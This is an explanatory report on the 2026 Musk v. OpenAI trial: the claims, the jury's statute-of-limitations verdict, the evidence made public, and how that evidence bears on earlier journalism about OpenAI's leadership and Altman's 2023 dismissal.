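# What the Musk v. OpenAI trial record confirmed, added to and left untested in earlier reporting on OpenAI

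## What was the Musk v. OpenAI trial, and what evidence did it make public?

*Musk v. OpenAI*, which the court lists as *Musk v. Altman*, was a civil lawsuit over the artificial-intelligence company OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own profit. A federal jury in Oakland, California, heard the evidence in April and May 2026 and found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether he was right. The case also made internal company records public. Both sides had to hand over private emails, texts and notes, and the people who had run OpenAI had to answer questions under oath about events journalists had been describing for years.

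### OpenAI and the people in the case

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Its founders worried about any one person or company controlling the technology. By 2017, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), they were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, but they could not agree on who would run it. Musk wanted control, either through a majority stake or by folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. He kept contributing money after he left, and Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* puts his contributions between 2016 and 2020 at $38,191,066.

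OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it by 2023. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss the chief executive, which it did when OpenAI was one of the world's most valuable start-ups.

OpenAI replaced that structure on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent and Microsoft about 27 percent. OpenAI (2026) told the court that the nonprofit remained in control, on terms the company had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Musk's lawyers said the nonprofit had been a "shell" since 2019, with its staff and intellectual property moved into the business.

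Eight people recur throughout the evidence:

- Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, and a defendant.
- Greg Brockman, co-founder and president, also a defendant, whose private journal became evidence.
- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and former chief scientist, who as a director voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.
- Mira Murati, former chief technology officer, who briefly ran the company after the dismissal.
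- Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former independent director, who voted with Sutskever.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and former independent director, who did the same.
- Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has four children with Musk.
- Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who presided.

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were leaving the board. Bret Taylor, who later testified as OpenAI's chairman, joined the board after Altman returned.

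### What Musk sued over

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, dropped that case in June, and sued again in federal court on 5 August. By November the federal complaint contained 26 claims. That month he also asked Gonzalez Rogers for an injunction, a court order that would have stopped an early version of the reorganisation before trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she refused but offered a quick trial on the core of the dispute, and that his lawyer Marc Toberoff said his side would accept. This is why the 2026 trial covered only a small part of the lawsuit.

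OpenAI then asked the judge to end the case without a trial. She largely refused on 15 January 2026 because the two sides disputed too many of the facts, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*. She said in court that part of the case was "whether a jury believes the people who will testify".

Musk dropped his fraud claims three days before jury selection. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported that two of the original 26 claims remained against OpenAI and its leaders. In the first, breach of charitable trust, Musk argued that he had given money for a particular charitable purpose and that the people holding it had used it for something else. In the second, unjust enrichment, he argued that the defendants had kept a benefit that in fairness they ought to give up. In a third claim, he accused Microsoft of aiding the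 breach of trust. OpenAI answered that Musk had donated without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce, and that he had himself supported a for-profit subsidiary. Its lawyers called the suit an attempt to hurt a competitor, since Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

Musk changed the remedy he sought shortly before the trial. In January 2026 he asked for disgorgement, the surrender of wrongful gains. His expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, calculated the amount by multiplying the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share and by the 50 to 75 percent he credited to Musk's contributions. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the money, more than $100 billion, would have gone from the nonprofit to Musk personally.

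On 7 April, in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) gave up any payment to himself and listed five other demands. He wanted a permanent order holding OpenAI to its founding commitments on safety and open research. He wanted Altman removed from the nonprofit board, and both Altman and Brockman removed as officers. The two men would have to give the charity their equity and other personal gains, and all other improper gains, including Microsoft's, would also go to the charity. His last demand, which he called the most fundamental, was to undo the conversion to a for-profit company altogether. OpenAI's lawyers complained of an ambush. Their objection to the timing was fair, because both sides had prepared for months around the earlier demand. Press estimates of the sum at stake ranged from $134 billion to about $150 billion.

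### The trial, from 27 April to 18 May 2026

The night before the trial, Musk texted Brockman about a settlement. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, and Musk replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America".

Gonzalez Rogers seated nine jurors on 27 April. Her *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gave Musk and OpenAI 24 hours each to present their cases and Microsoft eight hours, in short sessions from Monday to Thursday. She had first planned a single trial. *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026) reported that in mid-April all the parties accepted her proposal to split it, with the jury considering liability and a separate phase on remedies to follow. The parties also agreed that the jury would be advisory, which meant that the judge would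 decide the case and would not have to follow the jury's verdict.

Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk was the first witness, on 28 April. He stayed on the stand until 30 April and was followed by Jared Birchall, who runs his family office. By the end of the second week, the jurors had also heard from Brockman, Zilis, Murati, Toner, McCauley, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the former OpenAI policy researcher Rosie Campbell and the law professor David Schizer.

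In the third week, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified on 11 May, and Altman first took the stand on 12 May. Sutskever and Taylor had also testified by then, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Lawyers made their closing arguments on 14 May.

### A verdict about dates

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May. At 10:23, a court official handed the judge a note saying they had reached a verdict. She was in the middle of a hearing on remedies, which the verdict made moot.

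All nine jurors agreed that Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. The Ringer (2026) reported that the time limits for his two main claims were two and three years. Because he filed the federal suit in August 2024, the cut-offs were August 2022 and August 2021. Musk argued that he concluded only in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture. OpenAI argued that any harm he complained of had happened before 2021, and the jurors decided that he had known enough to sue sooner. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the others.

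Jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, as The Decoder (2026) noted, and did not reach the allegations themselves. They made no finding on whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust or whether Altman, Musk or anyone else had told the truth.

Gonzalez Rogers, who was not bound by the verdict, adopted it as the court's own within minutes and dismissed the claims, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. According to Fortune (2026), she also suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the deadline ran out is a question of fact. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact that are supported by evidence.

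Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A losing party normally has to wait until every claim in a lawsuit is finished, and the rest of this one, including OpenAI's counterclaims, was still pending. Local News Matters reported that his trial lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal at once. On 26 May, Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, described Musk's team as preparing both the appeal and a possible second phase of trial on his competition law claims. Public accounts since then mention no Ninth Circuit ruling, so the judgment of 18 May appears to stand as of December 2026.

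### What became public, and when

The trial record consists of three kinds of evidence. An exhibit is a document, such as an email, a text message or a page of notes, that one side puts before the court. It is good evidence of what somebody wrote on a given day, but the writer may have been wrong. A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before the trial, answering questions from lawyers for both sides. It is transcribed and often filmed, and lawyers may later play parts of it to the jury. Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters reported that jurors saw Murati's testimony this way. Live testimony is what a witness says in the courtroom, where the jury can watch the cross-examination. The complaints, motions and notices that lawyers file are argument, even when they quote evidence.

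This material came out over more than two years:

| Date | What became public | How |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Emails between Musk and the other founders | OpenAI posted them on its website days after the first lawsuit |
| November 2024 | More of the founders' emails | Musk's lawyers attached them to the amended complaint |
| December 2024 | A longer run of emails and texts about the for-profit plans | OpenAI posted them in reply |
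| Around the start of November 2025 | Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025 | Court filing |
| November 2025 | Texts between Altman and Zilis from February 2023 | Musk's lawyers filed them |
| Early January 2026 | Thousands of pages of evidence, with parts of many depositions | The court unsealed them |
| 28 April to mid-May 2026 | Trial exhibits and testimony | Open court, with exhibits posted daily |

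The emails each side published in 2024 are genuine, but each side chose ones that helped its own case. The January 2026 release went much further. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, found that it included partial depositions, all from 2025, of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley. So more than three months before the jury sat, anyone could read at least part of the sworn accounts of most of the central figures in the 2023 dismissal.

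During the trial, the judge required the lawyers to make each exhibit public by three o'clock on the day it was admitted. Reporters kept running lists of the exhibits, including Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The public could listen to the proceedings only from 4 May, when the court opened the audio stream it announced in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). Musk had finished testifying by then, so people outside the courthouse have to rely on the official transcript and the reporters who were there for his three days on the stand.

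The jury did not see everything in the case file. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers excluded a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal, along with deposition passages that quoted it. She treated the article as hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, because nobody who wrote it would be there to answer questions. She also excluded the findings of WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the removal for OpenAI. Lawyers could question Toner about an article she and McCauley had written in *The Economist*. The judge also allowed evidence of Musk's relationship with Zilis as "highly relevant" to Zilis's credibility and to her role as a go-between.

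These rulings allowed exceptions, such as to challenge a witness who said something inconsistent. Their main effect was that jurors heard about the dismissal from people who took part in it and from documents written at the time, rather than from press accounts.

Some of the evidence also became public more than once. Sutskever's sworn account came out in November 2025, again in the January release, and a third time when he testified in May. Much of what newspapers presented as a revelation that month had been in the public court file since the winter.

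## What had journalists reported about OpenAI before the trial, and on what sources?

Reporters had described many of the events in the trial record long before the lawsuit made any files public. Seven accounts, published between February 2020 and April 2026, cover much of what witnesses testified about in Oakland. Karen Hao, an engineer turned journalist, wrote or co-wrote three of them, and she said after the trial that it was good to see so much of what she had discovered laid out.

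All seven rely at least partly on sources the reporters did not name. A reporter who promises anonymity usually knows who the source is and can ask how that person came to know something. Readers can do neither, so they often cannot tell whether the source saw an event or heard about it from a colleague, or whether the source had a grudge against Altman or a job that depended on him. Some of the reporters also obtained internal documents, whose reliability depends much less on the motives of the person who leaked them.

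### Before the dismissal: February 2020 to March 2023

In 2019 OpenAI let Hao spend three days at its office to profile the company for *MIT Technology Review*. *The Times of London* later called this access unprecedented, in an interview that Prophecy Update (2026) reposted. Hao also did nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts, and quoted from an internal plan for OpenAI's communications. She wrote that many of the insiders insisted on anonymity because they were not authorised to speak or feared retaliation. *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a thread on an effective altruism forum, quotes that passage.

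Her main claim was that OpenAI behaved differently in private from how it presented itself in public. She wrote that competition and a growing need for money had eroded its founding ideals of openness and collaboration. According to The Next Web (2020), the profile showed a company buckling under its own ambition, whose charter, its published statement of principles, had become quasi-religious.

That is a judgement about a company's culture, which nearly three dozen interviews can support but no single email could prove. Readers who did not know which employees had talked could not tell how typical those employees were. Hao's visit helped because she could compare what staff told her privately with what their leaders told her in the office.

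The person who opened the forum thread thought Hao's profile painted "a rather shady image of OpenAI" and asked whether the company had replied. Hao says the company's leaders were unhappy with the profile and would not speak to her for the next three years.

Semafor, a news site, published the next major account, *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI*, on 24 March 2023. Its reporter, Reed Albergotti, wrote that Musk had told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google. According to the story, Musk proposed to take charge, and Altman, Brockman and the others turned him down. Gizmodo noted that Semafor had relied on several unnamed people familiar with the matter.

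Few people could have known first-hand what the founders said to one another in 2018. By 2023 Musk and Altman were on bad terms, so anyone close to either man may have been biased. Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'*, reported Altman's insult on the day of Semafor's story, along with Semafor's claim that the success of ChatGPT had made Musk "furious". The insult is not evidence for or against the account of the failed takeover. Readers could not check that account for almost a year, until OpenAI posted some of the founders' emails in March 2024.

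Gizmodo's version of the Semafor story shows the risk of relying on retellings. Semafor wrote that Musk, the investor Reid Hoffman and other backers had together pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. Gizmodo wrote soon afterwards that they had put in more than $1 billion. The difference between the money pledged and the money given is large, since Musk himself contributed about $38 million.

### First explanations of the dismissal: November 2023 to March 2024

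Hao and Charlie Warzel, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" on 19 November 2023, two days after the board removed Altman. They could work that quickly because Hao had already left *The Wall Street Journal* to write a book about the company. Big Think reported that she was in the middle of an interview when news of the removal broke. Willison (2023) noted in a short blog post that the article drew on her research for the book.

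The article relied on interviews with ten current and former employees. Hao and Warzel traced the crisis to the release of ChatGPT a year earlier, which they said had deepened a split between staff who wanted to launch products and staff who feared what the technology might do. Altman and Brockman wanted to commercialise faster, while Sutskever was increasingly worried about whether the company was still serving its charitable mission.

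Employees could describe that split because they had worked through it. Some had been at the company holiday party where, the article recounts, Sutskever led a chant of "feel the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person across most kinds of work). But they were much less able to explain a decision that a handful of directors had made in private.

Hao acknowledged this limit on 22 November in an interview with Justin Hendrix, who runs the website Tech Policy Press. Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, asked whether the public still did not know exactly why the board had dismissed Altman. She answered that this was "100% correct". She said that many people were leaking to the press and that she could not tell who was behind the stories. She also did not know whether Sutskever had started the move against Altman or had only delivered the message.

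Willison drew a firmer conclusion from the article, which he thought strongly supported the theory that the dismissal grew out of disagreement over speed and safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #12*, later called the safety explanation largely a false narrative spread by Altman's allies. He thought the directors acted because Altman had misled them. Hao and Warzel had good evidence that the company was divided, but in November 2023 nobody outside a small circle had good evidence that this division led to the board's vote.

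On 7 March 2024, *The New York Times* reported on the weeks before the board voted to remove Altman. Its reporter Mike Isaac (2024) announced the story in a post saying that Murati had approached the board in those weeks with concerns about Altman's leadership. The newspaper's unnamed sources said she had written Altman a private memo questioning his management, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024). A summary in Sumability's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup* (2024) dated her approach to the board to October 2023. According to that summary, the newspaper also reported that Sutskever had taken his own concerns to some directors, and that the board feared losing both executives if it did nothing about Altman.

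Murati immediately disputed the story in a Slack note to colleagues and publicly on X. She described a "strong partnership" with Altman and said she gave him feedback directly. The Decoder first headlined its article with the report that she was involved in the dismissal, then rewrote the headline around her denial. Six months later, Fortune (2024) still gave both versions without choosing between them.

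Her reply conflicted with only part of the story. Somebody who gives her chief executive feedback directly might well put it in a memo to him. The dispute was over whether she had also gone to the board and, if so, what she had meant to happen. She still worked for Altman when she replied, and the timing was awkward because Isaac had reported that OpenAI was days from naming new directors and closing its investigation of the dismissal. The Decoder's updated article reported that Altman had rejoined the board.

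Although its sources were anonymous, the *Times* story was easier to check than the *Atlantic* article because it named two executives and described specific things they had done within a few weeks of each other. Anyone who later obtained the memo or questioned Murati under oath could find out whether the story was right.

### Two books on one day: May 2025

Keach Hagey, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, gave a much fuller account of the dismissal a year later. Her newspaper ran an extract from her biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, at the end of March 2025, and the book came out on 20 May. Al-Sibai reported in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey used dozens of interviews with insiders for the extract. The newsletter article *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also attributed her story to "insider accounts".

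Hagey had more detail than any earlier reporter about what the directors knew. TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarised the main claims:

- Murati told the board that Altman's way of managing had caused years of dysfunction, and that Brockman went around her to deal with Altman directly.
- Sutskever sent Toner PDF files in which he documented what he considered Altman's lies, using Gmail messages that deleted themselves.
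- Directors found that Altman had misstated whether improvements to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had safety approval.
- Altman did not tell them that Microsoft had run a test of an unreleased version in India.

The first of these went well beyond what Murati had acknowledged in 2024. The second described documents that somebody might one day produce.

Mowshowitz called the extract by far the best-researched and most complete account of the dismissal. He added that anonymous sources had already told him his own earlier reconstruction was essentially right. Those sources may not independently corroborate the extract, because few people knew what had passed between Sutskever, Murati and the directors, and the same people may have spoken to both Mowshowitz and Hagey. Readers cannot check this because neither writer names their sources.

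Altman cooperated with Hagey. Shortly before publication he posted that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about him and the company, one by Hagey and one by Ashlee Vance, another technology journalist. He wrote that no book would get everything right, but that these two were trying. He posted this after the extract from Hagey's book was in print, which makes it hard to dismiss Hagey's account as based only on what his opponents said.

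Mashable identified the author Altman had left out of his post as Hao, whose *Empire of AI* went on sale the same day as *The Optimist*. In that post, Altman had also complained that some people were "so intent on twisting things". Hao told Mashable that OpenAI had promised for months to cooperate with her and never did. The company had sent her a comment after her 2020 profile, when she reported for *The Wall Street Journal* on Kenyan workers who read violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter. It defended the work as necessary to its mission. But Altman gave her no interview for the book, according to NPR's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book 'Empire of AI'* (2025), and OpenAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

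Articles differ on how many people Hao interviewed. C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes her own note on sources, which gives "over 300 interviews with around 260 people" and a large collection of correspondence and documents. Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, read her the note's breakdown of the 260. About 90 were current or former OpenAI people, and another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the data company Scale AI.

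That leaves roughly 130 people from outside those companies, including data workers in Kenya and Venezuela and campaigners in Chile. *The Times of London* therefore exaggerated when it wrote that Hao had spoken to "hundreds of former employees and people within Altman's inner circle". Still, ninety people from one company is far more than the ten behind the *Atlantic* article.

Hao wrote that people around Altman were unnerved by his "self-serving pursuit of power and his compulsive dishonesty". She was somewhat more balanced in conversation with Hendrix, saying that some of the people she interviewed loved Altman and others hated him, depending largely on whether they shared his aims. People who agreed with him had an extraordinary persuader on their side, she said, while those who disagreed had to stop everyone else from believing him.

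Besides covering Altman, she argued that the leading AI companies resemble colonial empires because they take data, labour, land and water from people who have little say. The Kenyan chapters follow Mophat Okinyi, who at one point had a quota of 15,000 pieces of content a month. In Chile she reported on residents who had fought a Google data centre that would draw on a public water supply during a drought. None of these subjects was at issue between Musk and OpenAI.

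Reviewers liked that breadth. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had worked in the White House, called the book a corrective to technology journalism "that rarely leaves Silicon Valley". The book also contained at least one significant error, a figure for data centres' water use that Hao corrected in November 2025, according to Wikipedia's entry on *Empire of AI*. The error has no direct bearing on what she wrote about OpenAI's leaders, for which she used different evidence.

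According to the same entry, Hao and Hagey drew on similar sources. Their books' agreement about the dismissal is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if one had worked from interviews and the other from the board's own papers. Comparing separate interviews with the same insiders can reveal a reporter's slips or show that a source's story is consistent, but if the source was mistaken, both books will contain the mistake.

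### The memos in *The New Yorker*: April 2026

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz added documents to earlier reporting. Their *New Yorker* article, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), appeared on 6 April 2026 and ran to more than 16,000 words. They conducted more than 100 interviews, according to The Trichordist, a blog that summarised the article, and obtained internal records. The article opened with the Sutskever memo, material that OpenAI's chief scientist had secretly sent to three fellow directors in the autumn of 2023. For weeks beforehand, they wrote, he and the other directors had been discussing whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company. Sutskever had once officiated at Brockman's wedding, in OpenAI's offices.

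*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online digest of the article, puts the Sutskever material at about seventy pages. A second digest, *Sam Altman and OpenAI*, reports that the journalists also had about two hundred pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a senior researcher who left OpenAI and co-founded its competitor Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the journalists' description of the two sets of papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

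These papers are better evidence than an anonymous recollection because Sutskever and Amodei compiled them while they still worked at OpenAI, before either had founded his own company and before anyone knew how the dismissal would end. Neither man could have adjusted his account to fit later events. But the papers are not neutral. Sutskever was writing for directors who were deciding whether to remove Altman, and he gathered the material that counted against Altman. Where Sutskever had not seen an incident himself, his memo is only as reliable as the person who told him about it.

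Farrow and Marantz still relied on unnamed sources for other parts of the story. They reported that six people close to WilmerHale's investigation of the dismissal believed it was designed to limit what would come out. They wrote that the law firm produced no written report and briefed two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, orally. They also reported that the firm seemed to have looked for clear crimes more than for the lack of candour that the old board had complained about. OpenAI could easily disprove the claim that there was no written report by publishing one. The claim about motive is harder to establish, because the six people were describing other people's intentions.

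Altman treated these reporters very differently than he had treated Hao. He gave them numerous interviews, so they could put the allegations to him and hear his answers. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) credited him for this and judged their article meticulously researched and sourced. Kate Klonick, a senior editor at the legal publication Lawfare, wrote in the introduction to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026) that the pair had built "a cohesive narrative with receipts".

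The article came out three weeks before jury selection, when Farrow and Marantz could already read much of the main witnesses' sworn testimony in the public court file. If a statement in the article matches that testimony, they may have taken it from the file rather than found it themselves, so the match may not independently confirm their reporting. The *Times* published its March 2024 story before Murati, Sutskever or any of the former directors had given a deposition, so this doubt doesn't apply to it.

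## What did Karen Hao and other journalists say the trial showed?

Hao's remark about seeing her discoveries laid out comes from an interview with *The Times of London*, *Karen Hao* (2026). Few other reporters made such a broad claim. Most wrote about particular witnesses and documents, and they disagreed about how much was new and whom it damaged.

### Hao's interview with *The Times*

The interviewer met Hao in London a few days after the trial ended, probably close to Friday 22 May. Hao spoke at the city's Conway Hall that day, in a conversation published as *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’* (Cadwalladr, 2026). *Empire of AI* had recently come out in paperback in Britain.

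Hao commented on the evidence in one sentence: "It was good to see lots of what I had discovered being laid out." The interviewer used the stronger word "vindicated" to describe how Hao felt while watching the trial. Hao's phrase "lots of" leaves open the possibility that the evidence did not cover some of her findings.

The interviewer connected the evidence only to Hao's history of how OpenAI turned from an idealistic nonprofit into a company that attracted heavy investment. The rest of the conversation was about her 2019 visit and the company's later growth. Hao recalled that OpenAI chaperoned her everywhere, gave a security guard her picture and warned staff on Slack not to talk to her without approval. In the passages that the blog Prophecy Update reposted on 30 May, neither Hao nor the interviewer named an exhibit or mentioned the 2023 dismissal.

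Hao's remark is weak evidence for any particular claim in the book, because she was judging her own work and readers cannot tell which findings she meant. The best clue is her answer at Conway Hall, when Cadwalladr asked about the main finding of Hao's 2020 profile. Hao repeated that OpenAI "was ultimately not portraying itself truthfully", and added that its public story had won it support and money. The founders' private emails and Brockman's journal can help test that, because they record what the leaders told one another at the time.

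Documents are less likely to confirm or refute some of her other recollections. For example, she told the same audience that she asked Brockman and Sutskever in 2019 why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this problem, and that Brockman paused for around 12 seconds before answering.

She also warned against putting too much weight on anyone's character. She thought the problem was that a few people make decisions for billions of others who have no formal way to hold them to account, and that replacing a bad leader with a good one would not change this. Most reporters at the trial focused on whether Altman told the truth, a question she thought secondary.

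### Old allegations, now under oath

The clearest match with an earlier report came on 6 May, when jurors watched Murati's video deposition. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a new model to go before the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviews new models for risk before release. She did not believe him. Gizmodo's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* pointed out that the allegation "was already public" because *The New Yorker* had featured it the month before, and added, "Now it's court testimony." In Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Harrison Dupré (2026) likewise treated Murati's answers as a sworn version of a long-standing allegation.

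Both writers took Murati's account of the safety review from The Verge, a technology news site that was covering the trial. All three outlets were therefore repeating one witness's account, so their agreement does not corroborate it.

Gizmodo also overstated what Murati's testimony confirmed. It summarised earlier reports that she had sent memos to Altman and to the board, and that his dismissal soon followed, then said she had "testified to the truth of this story". But the testimony quoted in the article is about the safety review, Altman's inconsistent messages to colleagues and the disorder at the company, not a memo to the board. The memo to Altman that came out at the trial dates from 30 September 2022, almost fourteen months before the board removed him.

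Other reporters agreed that much of the criticism was familiar. On 8 May, after a week in which former colleagues had attacked Musk's and Altman's leadership, Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) said, "These are not new criticisms". The day after the verdict, Seetharaman wrote for Reuters that "some of the accusations were not new".

Seetharaman gave more weight to the documents, especially Murati's 2022 memo and the records of Altman's investments, worth billions of dollars, in companies that worked with OpenAI. She also reported the evidence in Altman's favour. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings, and Taylor said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest.

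Seetharaman reported that during cross-examination, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses who had said that Altman misled or lied to people. One was Musk, who was suing Altman, and the eight were not all independent of one another. Toner testified that concerns raised by Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own concerns, so her judgement rested partly on theirs.

Journalists covering the trial noted that some of the testimony about Altman repeated earlier claims. In PBS News Hour's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Gerrit De Vynck of *The Washington Post* said that former directors and executives had "reiterated their claims in court" that Altman was manipulative and had shown a pattern of lying. While Toner's deposition was playing, Adi Robertson of The Verge noted that Toner had already described some of these events in a 2024 podcast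 (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026). A witness who repeats her story under oath takes a legal risk, which is a reason to take it more seriously, but corroboration has to come from someone else who saw the events or from a document.

De Vynck valued the trial mainly for its transparency. He told PBS News Hour that testimony from two very powerful men, along with details of Altman's personal investments, would help reporters and historians understand "one of the most important companies of our day". He did not say that the evidence had confirmed any particular report, and his point would hold even if it had contradicted earlier reporting.

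### Evidence that made the story harder to tell

Hayden Field, The Verge's senior AI reporter, thought the record complicated Murati's role more than it confirmed it. The subheading of *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) says that Murati had receipts, "but they mostly confuse her own story."

Earlier reports had said Murati more or less started the internal discussion about Altman and passed screenshots and other material to Sutskever. Field compared those reports with texts from the days after the dismissal, in which Murati was working for Altman's return. She was the first to sign the letter in which staff threatened to leave. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much the directors had been influenced by their conversations with her.

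The texts make it much harder to present Murati as one of the people who set out to remove Altman, but the earlier reports could still be right. She could have raised serious complaints without wanting the board to dismiss him, or she could have changed her mind when the company began to collapse. Field also quoted her as saying under oath that her concerns were "completely management related", which counts against treating her mainly as a witness about safety.

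In the same article, Field wrote that the public was getting a concrete look behind the scenes "for the first time". That was true of some exhibits, but the court had unsealed part of Murati's deposition in January.

By the day of the verdict, Field had reached a much broader conclusion. "Almost nobody in this saga seems worth trusting," according to Field (2026), in *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people*. Some of the evidence in that article counted against Altman, including a passage in which Brockman and Sutskever told him they had not been able to "fully trust" his judgements. Much of the rest concerned other people:

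- Zilis had asked Musk whether he would like her to stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing".
- Brockman had written in his diary that Musk could "correctly" say "we weren't honest with him" if OpenAI became a for-profit company without him.
- Achiam testified that Musk's plan for racing Google to advanced AI had been "obviously unsafe and reckless".

Field's examples usefully correct articles that treated the trial as an inquiry into Altman alone. They do not show that everyone was equally untrustworthy, because a private diary entry, a message to a friend and a former colleague's opinion are different kinds of evidence about different conduct. The headline also rests on the idea that the industry's main problem is its leaders' character, which Hao had rejected four days after the verdict.

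Field's colleague Elizabeth Lopatto wrote in the live coverage by Robertson and colleagues that Shivon Zilis's emails "aren't great for Musk", because in 2017 Zilis had argued for his plan to bring OpenAI into Tesla. In one email Zilis wrote that Tesla "solves the funding issue immediately". The emails helped OpenAI, whose lawyers said that Musk had supported a for-profit structure himself. Lopatto also noticed that Zilis's answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition.

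The reporters at the trial did not find any single exhibit decisive. On 11 May, before Altman testified, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" and said the case had become a contest over character.

### Newspaper articles as evidence

Lawyers used some of the earlier reporting in their questions at the trial. Lopatto (2026) recorded in her notes on Altman's cross-examination that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, brought up the *New Yorker* article and told Altman that it "basically calls you dishonest". OpenAI's lawyers objected. By then Molo had spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar, and the judge wanted him to move on.

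Musk testified that a 2022 scoop about Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment had made him fear he was the victim of a "bait and switch". The Information, which had published the scoop, pointed this out. His testimony makes the article relevant to what he knew and when, but it is not independent evidence that the article was accurate.

Mike Isaac of *The New York Times*, who watched from the public seats, discussed the trial in *The Courtroom Showdown Between Elon Musk and Sam Altman* (2026), an episode of the newspaper's podcast, The Daily. He said that years of articles about Altman telling people contradictory things, especially *The New Yorker*'s, had already damaged Altman's image before Molo opened by asking whether he was trustworthy. Treating Molo's questions as confirmation of those articles would therefore count the same reporting twice.

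### Idealism, power and who came out ahead

The founders' early emails persuaded Isaac that their fears about AI had been sincere. He told The Daily that he was usually cynical about grand talk of saving humanity, but that these men had talked the same way in private, when hardly anyone cared about the technology. They "weren't performing on an email chain of three people," he said. Three days after the verdict, in PBS's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026), he compared the emails to a time capsule.

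*In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (Axios, 2026) gave a darker account, describing an organisation whose leaders were soon "consumed by power struggles". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI regulation, told Axios that nobody could believe love of humanity was driving any of this.

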